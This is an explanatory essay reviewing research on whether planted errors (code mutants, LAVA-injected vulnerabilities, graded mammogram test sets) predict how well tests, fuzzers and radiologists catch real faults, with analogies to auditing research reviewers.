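Even tests that score 100% can miss a real fault. Suppose the museum also offers a discount to people over 65, but the programmer forgot to include it. The three tests still kill all four mutants, and a 70-year-old pays full price. The tool can only alter existing code, so none of its mutants resembles the missing discount.

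### The coupling effect

Mutation testing rests on the coupling effect, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced in *Hints on test data selection* (1978). They claimed that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch most of the complex ones.

This reassurance inference applies only to tests that kill every mutant, which is a very demanding condition. A suite that kills 90% of them doesn't qualify. Neither does a reviewer who catches all 50 labels that an auditor swapped, because the auditor could have planted thousands of other simple errors that the reviewer might have missed.

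Jefferson Offutt and others tested the coupling effect by combining two or more simple mutations in the same program to make complex faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that the effect held in these experiments.

In theory, tests that catch simple code changes should also catch real faults, because faults rarely cancel out. Suppose a program prints a number from 1 to 100 and contains two simple faults, A and B. A test that catches A when it is the only fault will miss the pair only if B turns the wrong answer back into the right one. If B changes answers at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 100. A second test, which catches B when it is the only fault, has the same chance of missing the pair, so if the two chances are independent, both tests miss it about once in 10,000 times. Cancellation is more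 likely if the program only answers yes or no, because B then has perhaps a 1 in 2 chance of reversing A's mistake. Two tests would then both miss the pair a quarter of the time, although a real suite usually has many more than two.

The argument only covers complex faults that consist of simple ones. The forgotten discount isn't a combination of small changes to the existing code, and neither is an algorithm that solves the wrong problem. Researchers have to study real faults to find out how many are like these two.

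### How many real faults have a matching mutant?

Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants of the code involved. When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that exposes it or strengthen an existing one. The researchers compared the test suites before and after this test change. They counted a fault as coupled to the mutants if the later suite detected at least one mutant that the earlier suite had missed, which was true of 73% of the faults.

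Much of the link came from whether a test ran the relevant code at all. The researchers made 480 of these comparisons, since some faults had several tests that exposed them. In 222 comparisons, the new test ran lines that no other test had run. It killed additional mutants 94% of the time, and 28 on average. In the other 258, the new test ran only lines that the suite already covered, but checked them in a new way. It killed additional mutants 59% of the time, and 2 on average.

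Something similar probably happens with human reviewers. A reviewer who never opens the appendix will miss both the easy and the hard errors in it, which lowers both catch rates regardless of her skill. An audit with easy errors may therefore be better for finding pages that nobody reads than for measuring how well people judge the pages they do read.

The study had about 640 mutants per fault, so killing two more also raises the mutation score by only about 0.3 percentage points. A test suite could miss the real fault and the two mutants coupled to it, kill all the other mutants, and score 99.7%.

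The 73% figure means that a test which catches the real fault usually kills an extra mutant. It doesn't show that a test which kills the mutant will catch the real fault, which is what an auditor needs to know. A developer who saw the surviving mutant might write a different test that kills it but misses the fault.

Later studies found similar shares. *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022) used two mutation tools on 337 faults from 15 projects and found that 80.7% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. But for every type of change the tools made, fewer than 4% of the resulting mutants were coupled to a fault.

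*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) used records of almost 15 million mutants at Google to study how programmers behave. Google's code review system shows programmers mutants that survived their tests. The more often a file's programmers had seen such mutants, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. This shows that their tests got better at catching mutants, but not necessarily real faults.

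The Google researchers studied real faults using a separate set of 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant went undetected by the tests that existed before the fix but was caught once developers added the tests that came with it. The existing tests already ran the code in question, so the link doesn't come only from the new tests running more lines. The Google result is also valuable because its bugs are independent of those in the other studies. Most research on this question uses Defects4J, the database of faults that Just and his co-authors built, so agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

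Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, set a stricter standard. They placed 32,002 mutants on the exact lines that developers had changed to fix 144 faults. A mutant counted as strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, and for the same reasons. Even on these lines, only about 10% of the mutants met this standard, and 74 of the 144 faults (51%) had at least one such mutant. Another 11% of the mutants caused failures only in tests that the real fault had not made fail.

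All these figures come from faults that somebody noticed, fixed and could reproduce. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept 357, partly because they needed an automated test that failed on each fault. Undiscovered faults may match mutants less often.

### Which faults have no matching mutant?

Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand and concluded that better mutation tools could have matched 32 of them, or 9% of all the faults (they round this to 10%). In one of these 32, the program looked for the first dot in a name when it should have looked for the last. A tool could imitate this by swapping similar library functions.

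The researchers could think of no suitable type of mutation for the other 63 faults, which they put at 17% of the total. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and developers had to modify or rewrite it. A few involved the limits of computer arithmetic. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. But a computer can return zero for the product of two nonzero numbers if the true answer is outside the range it can store.

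The Google researchers found the same pattern when they inspected 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs. For 23 of them, no obvious type of mutation would have helped. They concluded that mutants help programmers check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

Reviewers of research face the same distinction. A swapped label is a mistake in carrying out a plan, while a badly controlled experiment is usually a mistake in the plan itself. Just and colleagues found that for real faults that weren't coupled to mutants, a test suite's mutation score had a negligible or negative correlation with whether it caught the fault. If research errors are similar, catching more swapped labels wouldn't be evidence that a team is better at spotting bad experimental designs.

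A fault can be uncoupled even if it is only one line long, because it may be unlike any of the one-line changes that a tool makes. Laurent and colleagues found that developers had usually fixed uncoupled faults with small changes, and that in most cases the tools had mutated the code in question without producing a match.

### Do suites with higher scores catch more real faults?

A few researchers have compared the two catch rates directly. According to Just and colleagues, James Andrews and his co-authors found in 2005 that tests caught about the same share of mutants as of real faults. This would support using one rate to predict the level of the other, but it comes from a single C program of about 6,000 lines with 38 real faults. When Akbar Siami Namin and Sahitya Kakarla repeated the study with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation.

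Andrews and his co-authors also tested hand-planted faults, which were much harder to detect than the real ones. Given the earlier disagreement about which kind is easier to detect, there is probably no general rule.

Just and colleagues tested rank prediction on a larger scale. They used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites and studied 194 faults that some suites caught and others missed. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it caught the fault was usually moderate or strong. They then compared suites only on mutants in code that both suites ran, to remove the advantage of running more code. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault still had significantly higher scores.

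Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison ignored the size of the suites. A larger suite will kill more mutants and catch more real faults, even if its tests are picked at random. They studied 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes for each fault. Most of the correlations between mutation score and catching the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When the suites were all the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

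Chen, Gopinath and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that this method was flawed. The paper is partly a defence of earlier work by Just, who co-wrote it, but Papadakis's team shared its data for the reanalysis and the statistical point is good. A suite either catches a given fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a score that follows a bell curve can't reach 1. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do, and it approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none do.

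For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool could catch it. A random suite with 10% of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which looks weak on the usual scale but is more than half the maximum. For 15% of the faults, the maximum at this suite size was below 0.1, so even a perfect relationship would have looked negligible.

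Chen and colleagues also dispute that suite size is a confounder, meaning a separate cause that produces a misleading link between score and fault detection. Developers write tests to check particular behaviours, and the number of tests follows from that. More thorough testing leads to a larger suite, a higher score and more faults caught. In the same way, a careful reviewer may catch more errors of both kinds because she spends longer on each report. Comparing only reviewers who spend the same time would hide much of the benefit of being careful.

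Whether suite size is a confounder matters less if the goal is only prediction. If larger suites do better on both mutants and real faults, the mutation score still predicts which suite will catch more real faults. But the number of tests might predict this just as well. In the analysis by Papadakis and colleagues, size predicted detection slightly better than mutation score for the Java faults and slightly worse for the C faults. Using both was better than using either alone, but the predictions were still fairly poor.

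The two sides agree that mutants are useful for improving a suite. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest scores to all suites of the same size. For 138 of the 231 Java faults, the top suites were significantly more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points. The same was true for 59 of the 68 C faults, by an average of 46 points. They found no significant gain for the remaining faults.

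Chen and colleagues built test suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it killed a new mutant, and compared them with random suites of the same size. The mutant-based suites caught more real faults, but choosing tests that ran new lines of code worked at least as well until the suite had run every line it could. The best method was to cover the code first and then use mutants to choose further tests. They also used mutants to cut redundant tests from suites that caught a real fault, and most of the smaller suites still caught it.

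There is decent evidence for rank prediction when suites differ a lot in thoroughness, but much less when they are similar. The case for level prediction is poor. Chen and colleagues show that the correlations of 0.05 to 0.20 are too pessimistic, but they don't show what share of real faults a suite with a score of 85% will catch.

### Do harder mutants predict better?

Few mutants closely resemble any given real fault. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tests that failed on each mutant with those that failed on the real fault, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. For half the faults, the closest mutant scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. The total mutation score therefore depends mostly on irrelevant mutants, many of which almost any test would kill.

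An obvious remedy is to count only the mutants that are hard to kill. *Mutant Quality Indicators*, by Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon, tested this on faulty programs submitted to an online programming contest, focusing on 1,629 faults that fewer than 25% of the tests revealed. It called a mutant fault-revealing if every test that killed it also revealed the program's real fault. This matters to an auditor because catching such a mutant guarantees catching the fault, at least with the tests in the study.

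| | All mutants | Killed by at most 5% of tests | Killed by at most 2.5% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all mutants | 100% | 7% | 3% |
| Share of this group that is fault-revealing | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| Share of all fault-revealing mutants in this group | 100% | 42% | 18% |

Hard-to-kill mutants were more than five times as likely to be fault-revealing as mutants in general. Under a stricter cutoff for "hard to kill", the share of mutants in the group that were fault-revealing rose only slightly, from 16% to 18%, which suggests that the link with faults was about as strong. The paper concludes that the link is weaker for the hardest mutants, because the stricter group contains only 18% of all fault-revealing mutants, down from 42%. But that group is also less than half the size, so it would contain fewer of them even if the link were equally strong.

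Hard mutants have an advantage partly because the researchers kept only faults that fewer than 25% of tests revealed. By definition, a mutant that more than 25% of tests kill can't be fault-revealing. If only a third of all mutants are below that threshold, about 9% of that third would be fault-revealing, and the hard mutants' 16% would be less than twice as high. The true advantage is probably well short of fivefold.

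The reason a mutant is hard to detect also matters. Some mutants disturb the program's internal state but rarely affect its output, so most tests that trigger them still pass. These made up 21% of all mutants, but only about 1% of them were fault-revealing, a lower rate than among mutants picked at random. If an auditor makes planted errors hard to find by putting them where they barely affect the conclusions, those errors might also be poor substitutes for real ones.

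Matching the type of fault seems to help more. Of the real faults that were wrong arithmetic operators, such as a minus in place of a plus, 90% were strongly linked to mutants that swap operators. Almost half of the faults caused by missing code were only weakly linked to any mutant. An auditor who wants to know whether reviewers notice missing controls would therefore probably learn more by removing controls than by planting arithmetic errors that are harder to spot.

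### Do more realistic mutants predict better?

Researchers have also tried to make mutants look more like programmers' mistakes, often by training a model on past bugs. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) tested whether mutants that look like real faults also behave like them. They measured how similar the code looked with a score used to evaluate machine translation. They counted a mutant as behaving like a real fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail.

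How similar a planted fault looked to a real one was a poor guide to how similarly it behaved. In one example, a programmer had forgotten to check whether an item existed before using it. A simple mutation tool took the correct code and replaced the check's condition with "true", so that it always passed. The two faulty versions do exactly the same thing, but they score only 0.48 out of 1 for how similar their code looks.

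The researchers compared four tools on faults from Defects4J:

| Tool | How it plants errors | Share of real faults it matched |
|---|---|---|
| IBIR | Reverses known patterns of bug fixes | 76% |
| PiTest | Makes simple changes by fixed rules | 65% |
| µBERT | Uses the language model CodeBERT | 61% |
| DeepMutation | Uses a translation model trained on about 787,000 bug fixes | 10% |

These percentages partly reflect how many mutants each tool produced. The researchers limited DeepMutation to ten mutants per method (a small unit of code) but applied every IBIR pattern wherever it fit. When they compared equal numbers of mutants, µBERT matched about as many faults as PiTest, and IBIR stayed ahead by about 10%. DeepMutation's mutants were also easier to catch, even though its model was trained on real bugs. On average, about ten more tests caught each of them.

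CodeBERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and a current model could probably write subtler faults, including wrong algorithms that a rule-based tool can't produce. But an auditor couldn't tell from reading those faults whether they were good substitutes for real ones.

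## Do tools that find injected vulnerabilities find real ones?

Security researchers can test the link between planted and natural errors fairly directly by running the same tools on programs that contain both. The errors are vulnerabilities, or bugs an attacker could exploit, and most of the tools are fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Many fuzzers start from a valid file, change a few bytes at random, and keep the altered file if it makes the program run code that earlier files didn't reach. By repeating this, they gradually reach code deeper in the program.

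To find a bug, a fuzzer has to reach the faulty code, supply values that trigger the fault, and detect the failure. Similarly, a reviewer has to open the appendix, read it closely enough to see an odd figure, and recognise it as an error. Injected bugs may be easier than natural ones at some of these steps and harder at others.

### How LAVA injects bugs

Programs with well-documented natural bugs are scarce. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues report in *LAVA* (2016) that one team took about six months to assemble 14 of them. Their tool, also called LAVA, can inject a bug into a small program in about 15 seconds. It runs the program on a sample file and tracks each byte to find those that the program reads but hardly uses, such as an ignored header field. It then adds code that compares four of these bytes with a constant and, if they match, makes the program access memory that it shouldn't.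 Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary file almost never triggers the bug, but LAVA's users always have a file that does.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argued that these bugs are realistic because they sit inside real programs, respond to real input files and occur throughout a program's run. This is evidence about where the bugs are, but not about whether they are as hard to find as natural ones.

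In an early test, the researchers gave two tools five hours on each of 69 injected bugs. One was a fuzzer. The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves equations to find values that lead to a particular piece of code. For 59 of the bugs, the researchers varied how many of the 4.3 billion values would trigger the bug:

| Values that trigger the bug | Number of bugs | Found by the fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
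|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| About 16,000 | 11 | 9% | 9% |
| About 2 million | 14 | 79% | 21% |
| About 268 million | 12 | 75% | 0% |

The fuzzer was far better at finding the bugs that the most values could trigger, but only symbolic execution found a bug that just one value could trigger. That was one bug out of 12, so it may have been luck. It is clearer that narrowing the trigger made bugs much harder for the fuzzer, which guesses at random and so needs many guesses to be right. Narrowing the trigger made little difference to symbolic execution, because an equation is no harder to solve when it has only one solution.

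The researchers then built LAVA-M, a set of 2,265 bugs, each triggered by a single value, in four small programs. The two tools together found 41 of them, or 2%. Symbolic execution found 27 and the fuzzer found 16, but 2,136 of the bugs were in one program, `who`. In the other three programs, the fuzzer found 16 and symbolic execution found 9. *Of Bugs and Baselines*, a later blog post (2018), tested more fuzzers on `who` and warned readers not to choose a fuzzer based on the result.

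### How fuzzers learned to pass the test

LAVA-M became a popular benchmark anyway, and within a few years several fuzzers could find most of its bugs in two hours. Much of the improvement came from the shortcut of collecting all the constants in a program and pasting them into its inputs. This works because a program has to contain any constant that it compares with input bytes. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on AFL, a free fuzzer on which many others are based. AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs (2%) without a list of constants and 655 (76%) with one.

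Such lists can also help AFL find natural bugs, since real programs compare inputs with constants too, but they probably wouldn't make it nearly 44 times as good at finding them.

A benchmark like this can also mislead researchers about why a tool works. The designers of Angora, a fuzzer with outstanding results on LAVA-M, emphasised its new mathematical search method. Zeller, Just and Greshake (2019) found in *When Results Are All That Matters* that random search did about as well on LAVA-M. Angora was copying the constants into its inputs, which nearly always solved the problem on the first attempt, so the search was rarely needed. Angora's designers agreed that copying a constant solves such a condition immediately, but said their method helps with other conditions. Zeller and his co-authors still considered the method promising, and left open when it makes a difference.

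### Eighty-three years of computing and no natural bugs

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a competition to find injected bugs. Runs lasted from one to 28 days, and the study used 83.5 years of processor time. In the 16 Rode0day programs, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 injected bugs, or 85%.

Three of those programs (a database, a network analyser and a tool that identifies file types) also contained 50 natural vulnerabilities that had already been reported. The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 injected bugs in these three programs (76%) and none of the natural ones.

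However, many of the natural bugs were impossible to find in this experiment. Seventeen of those in the network analyser occur only when a user starts the program with certain options, which the fuzzers never used. Most of the 50 also needed a memory checker, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without one, the program often keeps running. The researchers had left the checker off because LAVA's bugs cause a crash without it. This setup suited the injected bugs, and any auditor could easily make the same mistake.

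How we interpret the zero depends heavily on how many of the 50 bugs were fair tests. If all of them were, the true catch rate on such bugs could be at most about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If only ten were, it could be as high as 31%. Three of the four natural bugs in the file-identifying tool were findable, but much harder to find than the injected ones. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues mention, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found these three, though never more than one in a 24-hour run. The fuzzers in the main study had found all 72 bugs injected into the same program.

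The natural bugs may also have been harder than usual. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the file-identifying tool for years, so developers had probably fixed most of its easy bugs already. A newly written program, or a first draft of a research report, still has its easy errors, so the difficulty gap between planted and natural errors could be smaller there.

### What the zero says about correlation

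The result counts against level prediction, since 76% of the injected bugs were caught but almost none of the natural bugs in the same programs were. It also counts against reassurance inference, but less strongly than it first appears, because some of the missed bugs were ones no fuzzer could have found.

But it doesn't show whether the fuzzers that are better on injected bugs are also better on natural ones. All eight found none of the natural bugs, and a correlation can't be calculated when one of the two scores never varies. Suppose one fuzzer has a 1% chance of finding each natural bug and another has a 0.1% chance. Even the better one would find none of the 50 about 60% of the time. The two rankings could therefore be identical, unrelated or opposite. Failure inference also went untested, because a counterexample would have to be a fuzzer that did badly on injected bugs and well on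 natural ones, and no fuzzer did well on natural ones.

To compare rankings, researchers need natural bugs that some fuzzers find and others miss.

### Why the injected bugs were easier

Bundt and colleagues attribute much of the difference to where the bugs were. LAVA puts bugs along the route that a sample file takes through the program, to guarantee that some input can trigger each one. Fuzzers also start from sample files, so they soon reach code near the bugs. The researchers called the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour the "main path", and 172 of the 204 injected bugs in the three programs were on it or one step away.

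The natural bugs seem to have been further from the main path than the injected ones. In the database, inputs known to trigger them ran about 10,500 blocks of code, and the fuzzers missed a third of those blocks. In the file-identifying tool, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but the researchers examined two of its bugs by hand and found that each lay at least two functions beyond the main path, behind conditions the fuzzers couldn't satisfy. Distance is a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes from few natural bugs, and it can't be the only one if 13 blocks were enough to stop eight fuzzers.

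One of the competition programs, an image decoder, had its 97 bugs just outside the code that earlier runs had reached. The fuzzers found one of them, compared with 94% of the bugs in the other 15 programs. Planting errors in less-visited places may therefore make them much harder to find. But nobody knows how many of the 97 could be triggered at all, because the injection method can't guarantee that a bug can be triggered outside the code that earlier runs reached. An auditor of research doesn't have this problem, because she can plant an error in an obscure appendix and still be sure that it is an error.

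### Making the trigger more complicated

The Rode0day bugs were also harder than LAVA-M's because many of them trigger only when three values from the input satisfy an equation, so a fuzzer can't simply paste in a constant. This made them slower to find. The median time per bug was about one minute for the easier group of LAVA-M programs, four minutes for the easier Rode0day programs, and about three hours for the harder Rode0day programs. But three hours is still well within the time most people would run a fuzzer.

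The harder bugs distinguished the tools better. Angora typically took 100 seconds to find one bug in the network analyser, while QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, took over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days.

But several fuzzers solved the equation by setting two of the three values to 0 or 1, which reduced it to matching a constant again, something fuzzers could already do. Even an obstacle that does stop fuzzers may not resemble what makes natural bugs hard to find.

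Geng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 natural ones. In LAVA-M, a set of artificial bugs, 92% of the comparisons with a constant involved a four-byte whole number. In the natural cases, only 17% did, while 51% involved a single character, which is much easier to guess. But programs had converted or recalculated the relevant input in 62% of the natural cases and none of the LAVA-M ones, which makes natural bugs harder to find.

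The researchers then changed the bugs in one LAVA-M program and ran AFL on each version five times, for five hours each. With a realistic mix of comparisons, AFL found far more crashes than in the original. With realistic recalculation of the input, it found none. With both changes, it still found significantly more than in the original. In these respects, the original LAVA bugs were harder for AFL than realistic ones would have been, even though they were easier to reach. An overall gap in difficulty can hide some differences that make planted bugs harder to find and others that make them easier, and their effects would depend on whether a tool can copy constants.

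### A reversal between Angora and AFL

Geng and colleagues also mention what looks like a clear failure of rank prediction. They write that Angora finds almost all of LAVA's bugs and AFL does worse, but that AFL found more vulnerabilities than Angora in some real programs. They credit this to *Typestate-Guided Fuzzer for Discovering Use-after-Free Vulnerabilities*, in which Wang, Xie and colleagues compared their own fuzzer with six others, including AFL and Angora.

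Wang and colleagues tested the fuzzers on 14 real programs with 15 known bugs, running each fuzzer eight times for 24 hours. AFL found 12 of the bugs and Angora found three. Angora couldn't run on two of the programs, but AFL still found 11 of the 13 bugs in the other programs. AFL also found all three of Angora's bugs, although Angora found two of them faster. The evaluation used only natural bugs, so the LAVA results in this comparison come from other experiments, with different programs and settings.

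Someone who chose Angora for its LAVA score would have done badly on these 15 bugs. But AFL's poor reputation on LAVA comes partly from running it without a list of constants. The 15 bugs were also all use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. To trigger one, a fuzzer has to make the program do several things in the right order. LAVA injects a different type of bug, which needs only one condition to be true, so the two sets of bugs differ in type as well as in whether they were injected or real.

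QSYM's results are similar but less extreme. It found the most injected bugs in 10 of the 16 competition programs that Bundt and colleagues used, but it found 11 of Wang and colleagues' 15 natural bugs, one fewer than AFL. A difference of one bug means little, but QSYM's large lead on injected bugs did not carry over to the natural ones.

Angora also couldn't process two of Wang and colleagues' programs, and in the study by Bundt and colleagues it failed to generate new inputs for four of the 16 programs. A benchmark of four small programs is unlikely to reveal that a tool often breaks on unfamiliar software, which can matter more than how well it searches.

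### Do more realistic bugs give the right ranking?

Some later benchmarks stay closer to natural bugs. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) describes two, RevBugBench and Magma. RevBugBench was built with FixReverter, a tool that looks for code resembling past security fixes and undoes the fix. The bugs therefore look like mistakes that programmers have made, but the tool's three patterns account for only 170 of the 814 recorded vulnerabilities that its developers studied. Magma puts past vulnerabilities back into newer versions of the same programs and adds a check that records when an input would trigger one. Its bugs occurred naturally, but people chose which ones to restore, and some can't be restored because the surrounding code has changed too much.

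Görz and colleagues used mutation testing, making 141,278 small changes to real programs and counting how many each of four fuzzers detected. AFL++, an improved version of AFL, detected 8.8%, Honggfuzz 8.7%, AFL 8.4% and libFuzzer 7.5%. They report that these results largely confirm the ranking from Magma, FixReverter and FuzzBench, a Google benchmark that mainly measures how much code a fuzzer reaches.

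The agreement with Magma is the best evidence for rank prediction among fuzzers, because it is between a ranking on planted errors and one on errors that programmers really made, but it is still weak. With only four fuzzers, the rankings can match largely by chance, and AFL++ could be expected to beat the older program it was built from. The scores were also very close. Of the mutants that at least one fuzzer detected, 79% were detected by all four, and Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on two of the seven programs. Results on both benchmarks seem to show that AFL++ is a good choice, but they give little idea of how it would compare with a very different tool.

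Fuzzers exposed most of the detected mutants simply by running the changed code. Görz and colleagues found that inputs generated from the unmutated programs accounted for 97.5% of the four fuzzers' combined detections. A ranking based on these mutants therefore largely reflects which fuzzer reaches the most code. Reaching more code also helps fuzzers find natural bugs, which may explain why different benchmarks agree.

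A fuzzer can run faulty code repeatedly without detecting the error if the program doesn't crash. The researchers examined 100 of the surviving mutants by hand. Eleven behaved exactly like the original program and five might have caused a crash, but the other 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that probably wouldn't make it crash. Adding a memory checker raised the best fuzzer's detection rate only from 8.8% to 9.1%, since most wrong results don't involve misusing memory.

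To check whether their mutants resembled natural bugs, Görz and colleagues reviewed 100 recent vulnerabilities and judged that 71 could each be reintroduced by one of their changes. That share is close to what earlier studies found when they matched real faults to mutants, but it doesn't show that a mutant is as hard to find as the original bug. Some of the 71 matching changes also break other functions. For example, a programmer might fix a vulnerability by adding a check that rejects bad input. Reversing the check lets bad input through again, but it also makes the program reject good input, which an ordinary test would catch at once.

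### Tools that read the code

Static analysers look for bugs by examining a program's code without running it. Developers often test them on collections of artificial programs. The largest collection, Juliet, has 86,864 programs covering 118 types of weakness. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point out that these programs are short and that data takes a simple route through them. In a large program, an analyser may have to follow a value through dozens of functions, so an analyser can score well on Juliet without being tested on much of what makes the job hard.

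Using natural bugs doesn't always solve this. In a 2004 comparison of static analysers that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues describe, researchers collected 14 natural bugs, but some of the analysers couldn't handle programs as large as the email server sendmail. The researchers therefore reproduced the essential part of each bug in a few hundred lines of code, which removed much of the difficulty.

False alarms are a bigger problem for static analysers than for fuzzers. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, so anyone can confirm the crash by running the program on that input. A static analyser only flags a suspicious line, and somebody has to work out whether it contains a bug. Wang and colleagues' tool begins with a static analysis, which flagged an average of 26,601 suspicious sequences of operations per program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that far too many of these were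 false positives, and they use fuzzing to find the real bugs among them. Even an excellent catch rate on injected bugs would be weak evidence that a static analyser is useful if it flagged this much.

Language models that read code could also do well on injected bugs by flagging code that looks out of place, without understanding what is wrong with it. Bundt and colleagues note that injected code may contain obviously machine-generated variable names, or steps that don't fit the rest of the program. Variable names don't affect a fuzzer, but they might influence a model. An auditor could test for this by also inserting harmless code in the same style. If the model flags the harmless code nearly as often, its catch rate mostly reflects an ability to recognise inserted code.

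The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides some evidence that systems using language models can find both injected and natural vulnerabilities. The finalists' systems combined language models with fuzzers and other tools to search widely used open-source software. DARPA announced in August 2025 that they had found 54 different injected vulnerabilities and 18 natural ones, which the organisers hadn't planted. This is more encouraging than the zero in the earlier fuzzing study, but nobody knows how many natural vulnerabilities the software contained, so 18 could be nearly all of them or fewer than 1%.

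## Do radiologists who find obvious cancers also find subtle ones?

Radiologists who screen mammograms (breast X-rays) look through many healthy cases to find the few with cancer. Researchers can test them on old mammograms from women whose later medical records show whether they had cancer. The cancers in these tests occurred naturally, so there is no origin gap. Researchers can also compare each radiologist's test score with her record in the clinic, where later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers she missed. Radiologists call the catch rate "sensitivity". Their "specificity" is the share of healthy women they clear, or 100% minus the false alarm rate.

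### A test with cancers graded by difficulty

The study closest to this question is Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*. It tested 83 US radiologists, only five of whom were breast imaging specialists. Three senior specialists graded each cancer as obvious, intermediate or subtle. The researchers then made five test sets of about 110 mammograms each, varying the number of cancers and the share that were subtle. Each radiologist read one of the first four sets, and 48 of them read the fifth about two years later. In every set, the radiologists decided which women to recall for further examination, as they would in the clinic.

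The researchers ranked the radiologists by their catch rates on the test and in the clinic, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Across all five sets, the correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.36, so there may have been no relationship. It was 0.46 for the two sets with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, but slightly negative and not significantly different from zero for the two sets with 30 cancers.

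Miglioretti and colleagues concluded that a test set reflects clinical performance better when it contains few cancers and they are hard to detect. Their reasoning about difficulty is the ceiling effect again, and it would support planting hard errors in an audit. But the results for the individual sets don't fit this explanation very well:

| Test set | Cancers | Subtle cancers | Radiologists compared | Correlation with clinical catch rate |
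|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 16 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 (13%) | 11 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 15 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 20 | 0.44 |

Difficulty alone can't explain why some test sets predicted clinical performance better than others. Set 4 had ten subtle cancers, which should have made it the most predictive if subtle cancers made a test more predictive, but radiologists who did well on it tended to do worse in the clinic. Among the sets with 15 cancers, the harder ones had higher correlations with clinical performance, but among the sets with 30 cancers, the harder one had a much lower correlation.

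The number of cancers isn't a convincing explanation either. A test with 30 cancers measures each radiologist's catch rate more precisely than one with 15, so it should correlate better with clinical results. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that the sets with fewer cancers were more like the clinic, though they say it is unclear why this would help. About 14% of the mammograms in those sets had cancer, compared with 28% in the others and 0.5% in the clinic, so neither kind of set was much like the clinic.

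Chance may be the best explanation. With only 15 radiologists, the confidence interval for Set 4 runs from −0.81 to 0.00. If the true correlation were the same for all five sets, differences this large would still occur about one time in 16, which is too often for them to support a theory of test design.

The 0.46 also depends on counting a recall as correct if the woman had cancer or if the specialists thought her mammogram justified a recall anyway. In Set 2, 21 of the 36 women whom radiologists were supposed to recall were healthy. Counting only cancers, the correlation for the two harder sets with 15 cancers falls to 0.37. The easier set with 30 cancers then has a correlation of 0.38 and the harder one still has −0.51, the opposite of what the difficulty explanation predicts.

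### The subtle cancers weren't very hard

Most radiologists would catch many of the cancers that the specialists called subtle. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* uses a test set with the same composition as Set 5 and reports that the original clinics had caught all three obvious cancers, six of the seven intermediate ones and four of the five subtle ones. Five cancers are too few for a reliable rate, but if clinics usually catch 80% of subtle cancers, a "hard" test set contains mostly easy errors.

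Sets 1 and 2 also differed by only three subtle cancers, so Miglioretti and colleagues compared two fairly similar mixtures. A real comparison of easy and hard cases would need one set in which radiologists caught nearly all the cancers and another in which they missed most of them.

The hardest cancers may also be missing from the clinical records. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer only if doctors diagnosed it within a year of her mammogram. A woman whose tumour stayed hidden for three years would therefore count as healthy, and the radiologist who cleared her would count as correct.

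### Chance makes the correlations look weaker

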